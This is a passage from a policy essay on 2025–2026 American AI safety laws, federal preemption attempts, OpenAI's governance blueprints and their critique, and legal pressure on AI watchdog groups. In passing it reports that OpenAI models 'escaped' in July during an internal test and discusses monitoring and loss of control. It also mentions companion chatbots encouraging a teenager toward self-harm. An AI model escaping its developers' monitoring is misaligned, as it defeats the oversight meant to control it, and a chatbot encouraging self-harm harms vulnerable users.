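Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to the blog anintent, which cites NBC News.

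The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as a check on whether companies comply with their own standards. Brundage and colleagues had proposed broader audits that would also compare a company with the best practice in its industry. Even with the narrower check, an auditor could have found out whether OpenAI's monitoring covered the models that escaped in July, provided that OpenAI's framework promised such monitoring.

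The three laws affect people well beyond the states that passed them. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and a developer can hardly run a separate safety programme for each. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the states are setting de facto national standards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

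SB 315 also reserves AI regulation to the state, so cities such as Chicago can't write their own rules. Some members of Congress want to impose a similar restriction on the states.

### Chatbot laws for minors

In October 2025, Newsom signed one bill on children's use of companion chatbots and vetoed a stricter one. The bill he signed, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires operators to publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53.

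Common Sense Media had sponsored the stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. Newsom objected that restrictions this broad could amount to a complete ban for minors.

The difference matters for anyone who tests chatbots with accounts posing as teenagers. Under AB 1064, a transcript of a companion chatbot encouraging a supposed 13-year-old to starve themselves would have been strong evidence of a violation, because it showed what the product could foreseeably do. SB 243 mostly requires procedures, so the same transcript might only show that a company's protocol had failed once.

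### What survived

| Recommendation | Groups that pressed for it | Bill or law | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | METR; the sponsors of SB 53 | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Enacted in three states; companies choose most of the content |
| Incident reporting | The sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Enacted in three states |
| Whistleblower protection | The sponsors of SB 53; Future of Life Institute | SB 53, SB 315 | Enacted in California and Illinois |
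| Independent audits | The sponsors of SB 1047; Brundage and colleagues; Future of Life Institute | SB 1047, SB 315 | Vetoed in California; enacted in Illinois, starting in 2028 |
| Binding thresholds for holding back a model | The sponsors of SB 1047 | SB 1047, first version of the RAISE Act | Vetoed in California; removed in New York |
| Protections for minors using chatbots | Common Sense Media; CCDH | SB 243, AB 1064 | Procedures enacted in California; stricter limits vetoed |

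The groups were most successful with measures that many developers had already adopted voluntarily. A company that already had a framework had to change little to comply with a law requiring one. Neither governor accepted the binding thresholds, which would have taken the final decision on a release away from the companies.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress could replace all these state laws with a national one, a step known as preemption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a Center for American Progress report critical of such measures. That attempt also failed.

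President Trump called for a single federal standard and in December signed an executive order on a national AI policy. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that overriding the states will require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches involved. According to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 29 November 2026), EPIC has contested every federal move since that December and maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. EPIC's argument does not rule out preemption by an act of Congress.

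In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the most serious attempt at a compromise. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

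Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but concluded that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Audits twice a year would be a large improvement on SB 53, which requires none. But the states have passed three laws while Congress has passed none, so a freeze on state laws would stop the only legislatures that have updated the rules.

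In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require model documentation, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed the audits. By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

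### A close reading of OpenAI's June blueprint

OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, in June. The company proposed "reverse federalism", its term for having Congress adopt the common core of the three state laws and then override state laws on the same risks. It also wanted a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, and a programme to make society more resilient to AI risks. It would leave some subjects, including the protection of young people, to the states.

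The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit think tank, published a review two weeks later. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) commented on the plan's provisions one by one and asked what Congress would have to build to make each work.

Khan accepted several parts. The transparency duties could start quickly because companies and states have already produced usable templates. Whistleblower protection is also easy to legislate because older laws on corporate fraud supply the wording. Khan thought it was reasonable to ban federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier models. Khan also found a focus on catastrophic risks defensible, although it leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud. The table shows the main objections.

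| OpenAI's proposal | Khan's objection | What Khan suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Public frameworks and reports, with redactions | The developer decides what to withhold, and the audit doesn't check the redactions | Fixed contents and dates, a confidential full version for a regulator, and someone to settle disputes |
| Annual outside audits | The developer pays the auditor, and hardly any qualified auditors exist | Rotation or independent selection of auditors, or assessments by government staff |
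| Reports of critical safety incidents | OpenAI doesn't define them | A clear trigger, deadline, recipient and confidentiality rule |
| CAISI evaluation before release | CAISI can't block a release, and a developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline | Funding that matches the workload, or a limited extension |
| Liability for severe harms | This is a principle without a legal standard | Rules on the required care, who can sue, and whether compliance is a defence |
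| Override of state laws | State laws could lapse before the federal system works | A precise definition of the risks covered, and a federal system that works from the day state laws lapse |

The missing definitions affect most of the plan. OpenAI never defines "severe risk", yet the duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability all depend on it. Khan points to a 2022 federal law on cyber incidents; four years later, it still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. There is also no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up its own development). OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the measurements with the companies, but Khan fears this would let the companies influence what counts as dangerous. Khan would accept industry input if CAISI published its methods, had others validate them and kept the final say.

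The deadline rule is the weakest part of the plan. Suppose CAISI has 30 days to complete each evaluation, each evaluation takes one team 20 days, and five developers submit a model on the same day. With one team, CAISI finishes the first evaluation on day 20 and the second on day 40, so four of the five models can go on sale without a completed evaluation. With three teams, it still misses the deadline for two. The evaluators would have the least influence when developers were releasing models fastest. Extending the deadline would fix this, but it would also give the government some power to delay a release by working slowly, which OpenAI wanted to avoid.

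Even an evaluation completed on time would only be advisory. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and could face liability later. Khan thinks this arrangement is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo one. By the time of the review, Anthropic had published a different proposal, which Khan describes as a testing system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

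Khan's main worry is that Congress can override state laws on the day it passes a statute, while CAISI would need years to develop its measurements and certify auditors. In the meantime, SB 53 would no longer apply and its replacement wouldn't work yet. OpenAI had partly anticipated this, since it wanted Congress to act against state laws only with the federal framework "in place". But that phrase could mean that Congress has passed the law, even if CAISI can't yet carry it out. Congress could close the gap by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal equivalent is operating.

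Khan's proposal for government assessments is less convincing. With only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them directly without waiting for a private auditing industry to develop. Government staff would also be more independent of the companies than auditors the companies pay. But Khan doubts that CAISI will have the staff for its evaluations, and government assessments would need many of the same experts. The assessments would also depend on the priorities of whichever administration was in power.

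### From the June blueprint to November's "speed limits"

OpenAI published its second blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, on 21 October, after the Hugging Face breach. It again calls for transparency rules, public evaluations before release and support for independent assessments. But its concrete new proposals concern cybersecurity, so it leaves most of Khan's objections about audits, deadlines and preemption unanswered.

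OpenAI did change its position on the scope of regulation. The June plan covered incidents "involving deployed models", and the breach happened during an internal test, so OpenAI's own reporting rule might not have applied to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that by August the company wanted California to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation. The October blueprint uses the breach to argue for better monitoring and incident response. It also calls for security requirements for users and for companies that host or deploy models. The breach probably influenced these changes more than any outside review did.

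OpenAI has also moved towards firmer limits. In September it asked Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*), though these could stop a release only if someone had the power to enforce them. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the company was preparing proposals for mandatory "speed limits" on the most powerful systems. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

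This comes closer to the hard stop that Khan found missing in June. But officials can't enforce a limit without a way to measure what it restricts, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* still called for common measurements in September.

### Three objections to the laws

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it burdens small firms and protects large ones. OpenAI used this argument against state rules in 2025, when it wrote to Newsom that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb the costs. In 2026, Darren Kimura of AI Squared made the same argument about the stricter version of SB 53 that OpenAI wanted by then, but told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the protections might be necessary anyway.

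SB 53 largely avoids this problem for small companies, because its main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, but a company that has just crossed that line still faces it. If compliance cost $10 million a year, for example, it would take 2% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million but only 0.05% for one earning $20 billion. Audits and mandatory evaluations would increase the difference. Duties that grow with a developer's size, as in the FRONTIER Act, are a sensible response. The revenue threshold could also exempt a well-funded start-up from the main duties if it trained a dangerous model but had almost no sales.

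Critics of SB 1047 also argued that its thresholds would become outdated. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they feared that the bill would come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones that were just as capable. Both could happen. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. If training methods also become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, far below the threshold.

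This is a strong objection to a fixed number, but not to having a threshold at all. SB 53 still uses 10²⁶ operations, although it adds the revenue test and requires a state agency to recommend updates every year, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. A separate Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models instead of particular models. That approach should stay suitable for longer, because a company's size changes more slowly than the cost of training.

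Other critics say that disclosure changes little without audits. The case of OpenAI's missing risk tiers partly supports them. The Midas Project could find the omission because OpenAI had published its framework, but it couldn't find out whether the company had assessed the risks privately. Defenders of SB 53 see disclosure as a first step. Brookings describes it as a way to build the information that future policy will need, and an auditor in Illinois will need a published framework to check a company against. The critics are right about safeguards that operate only inside a company, and SB 315 won't require outside checks of those until 2028.

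## Lawsuits, subpoenas and funding: the independence of the critics

Encode had three full-time employees when it helped to promote SB 53, California's AI safety bill. In August 2025, while legislators were still debating the bill, a sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. OpenAI demanded Calvin's private communications about the bill, among other things. Small groups are vulnerable to this kind of pressure, but they can also have interests of their own, which OpenAI said it was trying to uncover.

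### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI issued the subpoenas during its litigation with Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and later sued it over its non-profit mission and governance. In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of a "relentless" campaign to bring it down. It came to suspect that some of its critics were part of that campaign. According to Gizmodo, an OpenAI representative on a call with non-profits that opposed its restructuring suggested that competitors were funding them and asked them to "reveal themselves".

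OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, Calvin, the Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston. The Decoder reports that the company also took legal action against the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and several other small groups that had criticised the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the nine requests for documents in the Encode case, and Mowshowitz reproduces them in *OpenAI #15*. Five concerned Encode's links with Musk, and in some cases with the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. A sixth concerned Musk's February 2025 bid for OpenAI and any other offers. In the other three, which had no such limit, OpenAI asked for the identities of all Encode's funders, with amounts and dates, every document Encode had about OpenAI's governance, and every document it had about SB 53.

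Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a commercial competitor, because Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not fully disclosed its funding. He said lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower request. He also said OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other rules.

Johnston replied that neither he nor the Midas Project had taken part in Musk's case. He said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund him, but the company effectively asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and partner group he had spoken to about the restructuring. Kwon answered that the Midas Project had campaigned in support of Musk's position.

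OpenAI's question about Musk's money was reasonable, at least for Encode, which had filed a brief in the lawsuit and should have expected to be asked whether one of the parties was paying it. OpenAI's request for documents about SB 53 is much harder to defend. The bill had no obvious connection to Musk's claims, and OpenAI was lobbying on it at the time. OpenAI had urged Governor Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's Code of Practice. Encode's documents could have shown OpenAI how its opponents planned to respond. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

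Encode objected and handed over nothing. Calvin says OpenAI never replied, and Kwon later said that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties gather evidence, had closed. So there seems to be no ruling on whether these subpoenas were proper. However, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI, at least for now, from further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion bid and any involvement by Meta or Zuckerberg. Three of the nine requests to Encode touched on these subjects. OpenAI later won the case because Musk had sued too late, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions* (2026), so the result does not show who funds its critics.

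A subpoena can harm recipients even if they never hand over a document. In The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that the groups would face heavy legal fees whether they complied or fought, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay those fees. If one of Encode's three employees had spent a month searching old messages, the group would have lost a third of its staff time for that month.

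### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

X sued CCDH in July 2023 over its reports on harmful content on the platform. According to Courthouse News, X complained that CCDH had broken the platform's terms of service by using a scraping tool to copy posts automatically, and had then run a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers.

Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* on 25 March 2024. He relied on a California law that lets defendants quickly end weak lawsuits over statements on matters of public interest. "This case is about punishing the defendants for their speech," he wrote, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. He also noted that X had filed a similar suit against another watchdog, Media Matters, in November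 2023.

X appealed and said that its claims concerned data security, not speech. According to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*, X also alleged that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is an activist organisation that manipulated the data to hurt X's business. CCDH is a campaigning group, as X says, and describes its goal as increasing "the economic and reputational costs" for platforms that help to spread online harms. But a campaigner's report can still be accurate. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, one appeal judge doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information, and another questioned X's claim for damages, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

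X's argument about scraping has some force, because whether someone broke a contract doesn't depend on what they published afterwards, but its claim for damages is a problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute and other civil-liberties groups argued that companies shouldn't be able to sue for breach of contract to recover losses caused only by criticism. If they could, a platform might forbid scraping in its terms and then sue anyone who published an embarrassing count. The estimates of sexualised Grok images, for example, all required researchers to collect thousands of posts.

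### The attempt to bar CCDH's chief executive

In December 2025, the US government imposed visa bans on Imran Ahmed, CCDH's British founder and chief executive, and four other Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. The government accused them of working to censor free speech or of unfairly targeting American technology companies with burdensome regulation, according to Arab News' *Judge grants injunction blocking US from detaining British anti-disinformation activist*. Ahmed already lived in New York, so he faced possible detention and deportation.

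Imran Ahmed sued Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025) explains that the government relied on a law that allows deportation on foreign policy grounds. Ahmed argued that the government was punishing him for his research and advocacy on social media, in violation of his constitutional rights. The next day, Judge Broderick temporarily blocked the government from detaining or deporting him.

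In July 2026, another judge, James Boasberg, stopped the State Department from enforcing the broader policy until he decides a lawsuit by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. Ars Technica's *Judge* (2026) reports that the policy authorises immigration investigations but doesn't itself require deportations. The government had used it against non-citizens who work on disinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, and trust and safety. Many people in trust and safety work for the technology companies, so the policy could weaken the companies' own safeguards as well as outside research.

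None of this silenced the best-known groups. CCDH published its Grok estimate about a month after the order protecting Ahmed, and the Midas Project made all three of its allegations about OpenAI's framework after receiving a subpoena. But these groups had lawyers and public attention. If a researcher on a temporary visa decides not to test a chatbot, or a small charity drops a report because it can't afford a lawsuit, the public will probably never hear about it.

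### Who funds the critics

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary told The Decoder that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding. She wanted to know whether their backers own shares in OpenAI's competitors. Encode replied that OpenAI seemed unable to believe Encode's staff simply cared about the issue. X had made a similar complaint about CCDH's funders in its lawsuit.

The complaint is partly fair. CCDH says that philanthropic trusts and members of the public fund it, but its funding statement doesn't name any of them. Readers can't tell whether a large donor has a financial interest in one of the companies CCDH criticises, or in a competitor. Encode says Musk has never funded it. The Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's known supporters, gave it $250,000, a large sum for such a small organisation.

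Groups that work inside AI companies find it harder to avoid all industry support, and METR and Transluce both accept free models or computing. Government money, which paid for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's chatbot study, avoids dependence on the companies but could make a group reluctant to criticise the government's AI policy.

Critics of the AI safety movement also argue that a few donors shape its agenda. The links between the groups give this some support. The Future of Life Institute has funded Encode, chose Encode's founder as a grader, and borrowed indicators from SaferAI. So when the institute and SaferAI both mark companies down for vague capability thresholds, the two findings aren't fully independent.

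But shared funding doesn't show that a donor dictated anyone's views. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, and the institute's grant came four years later. A donor may simply support people who already agree with it. That can still distort the debate, because groups whose views donors like will grow while others struggle.

The theory that Musk is behind OpenAI's critics has less support. His early backing of the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI some reason to ask about a link, but both the institute and the Midas Project have also criticised his company, xAI.

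### Election spending on both sides

Some of the industry's political spending is public. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums for election campaigns but must report its donors. It supports candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. According to NOTUS, its main donors in 2025 included OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Perplexity.

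The reported totals vary because they cover different organisations. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports more than $50 million for Leading the Future alone. According to the spending tracker Citation Needed, one affiliate, Build American AI, is a non-profit that campaigns against stricter AI regulation and doesn't have to disclose its donors. The industry's side therefore has the same lack of disclosure that OpenAI complains about in its critics.

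Supporters of stricter rules also spend heavily. Fortune (2026) reported in late June that "pro-safety" groups such as Public First Action had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million by "pro-innovation" groups. WYSU (2026) cites a lower combined total of $43.3 million by mid-July, for congressional races only.

Fortune describes the contest as one between companies that favour widespread regulation, like Anthropic, and those that want more freedom to innovate, like OpenAI. Even a call for stricter rules can serve a company's interests. A law that requires safeguards Anthropic already has, for example, will cost Anthropic less than a competitor that has to build them. This doesn't make the law a bad idea, but voters should know that the company has an interest in it.

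By the summer, AI companies had got very little in return for their spending across 35 elections, according to Fortune. After the June primaries, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that candidates who wanted AI safety regulation were "far from silenced". But in July, Leading the Future still had $31 million for the midterms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

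### What critics should disclose

A critic's funding matters most when readers can't check the findings themselves. If Musk had secretly paid for the Midas Project's September complaint, OpenAI's system cards would still have lacked the promised risk tiers, and anyone could have confirmed this in a few minutes. CCDH's Grok estimate is much harder to check because it depends on how an AI tool classified the pictures, so readers have more reason to ask who funds CCDH.

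| What to disclose | What readers can then judge |
|---|---|
| Large donors, the amounts, and any stake they have in an AI company | Whether someone who benefits from the finding paid for it |
| Past work for the companies, and grants between critics | Whether a reviewer is assessing its own work, and whether two critics are really independent |
| Prompts, replies and the label for each reply | Whether the labels are fair, and whether another team gets the same result |
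| The reason for each score | Whether a low score reflects a missing safeguard or a disagreement about values |

SaferAI sets the best example on the last of these, because it published its reasons for every score. Harmful raw data, such as the Grok images or detailed advice on self-harm, is harder to publish. A group could instead let a few outside researchers relabel a random sample and publish how often their labels matched the originals.

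Full donor lists may also discourage people from giving to a critic, because a powerful company could find out their names. Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's request for all of Encode's funders partly because American law protects the privacy of such associations. A reasonable compromise would be to name every donor who provides more than 5% of the budget ($100,000 for a group with a $2 million budget), along with any smaller donor known to have a large stake in an AI company. This would largely answer O'Leary's question without exposing every supporter.

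Donors can also influence which companies a group examines without changing any of its findings. A competitor of OpenAI could pay for an accurate study of ChatGPT's failures and leave its own chatbot untested. Critics can reduce this risk by explaining how they chose their targets and by testing several companies in the same way. CCDH's earlier report, *Fake Friend*, tested only ChatGPT, so a parent who read it couldn't tell whether another chatbot would have been safer. *Killer Apps* later ran the same tests on several chatbots.
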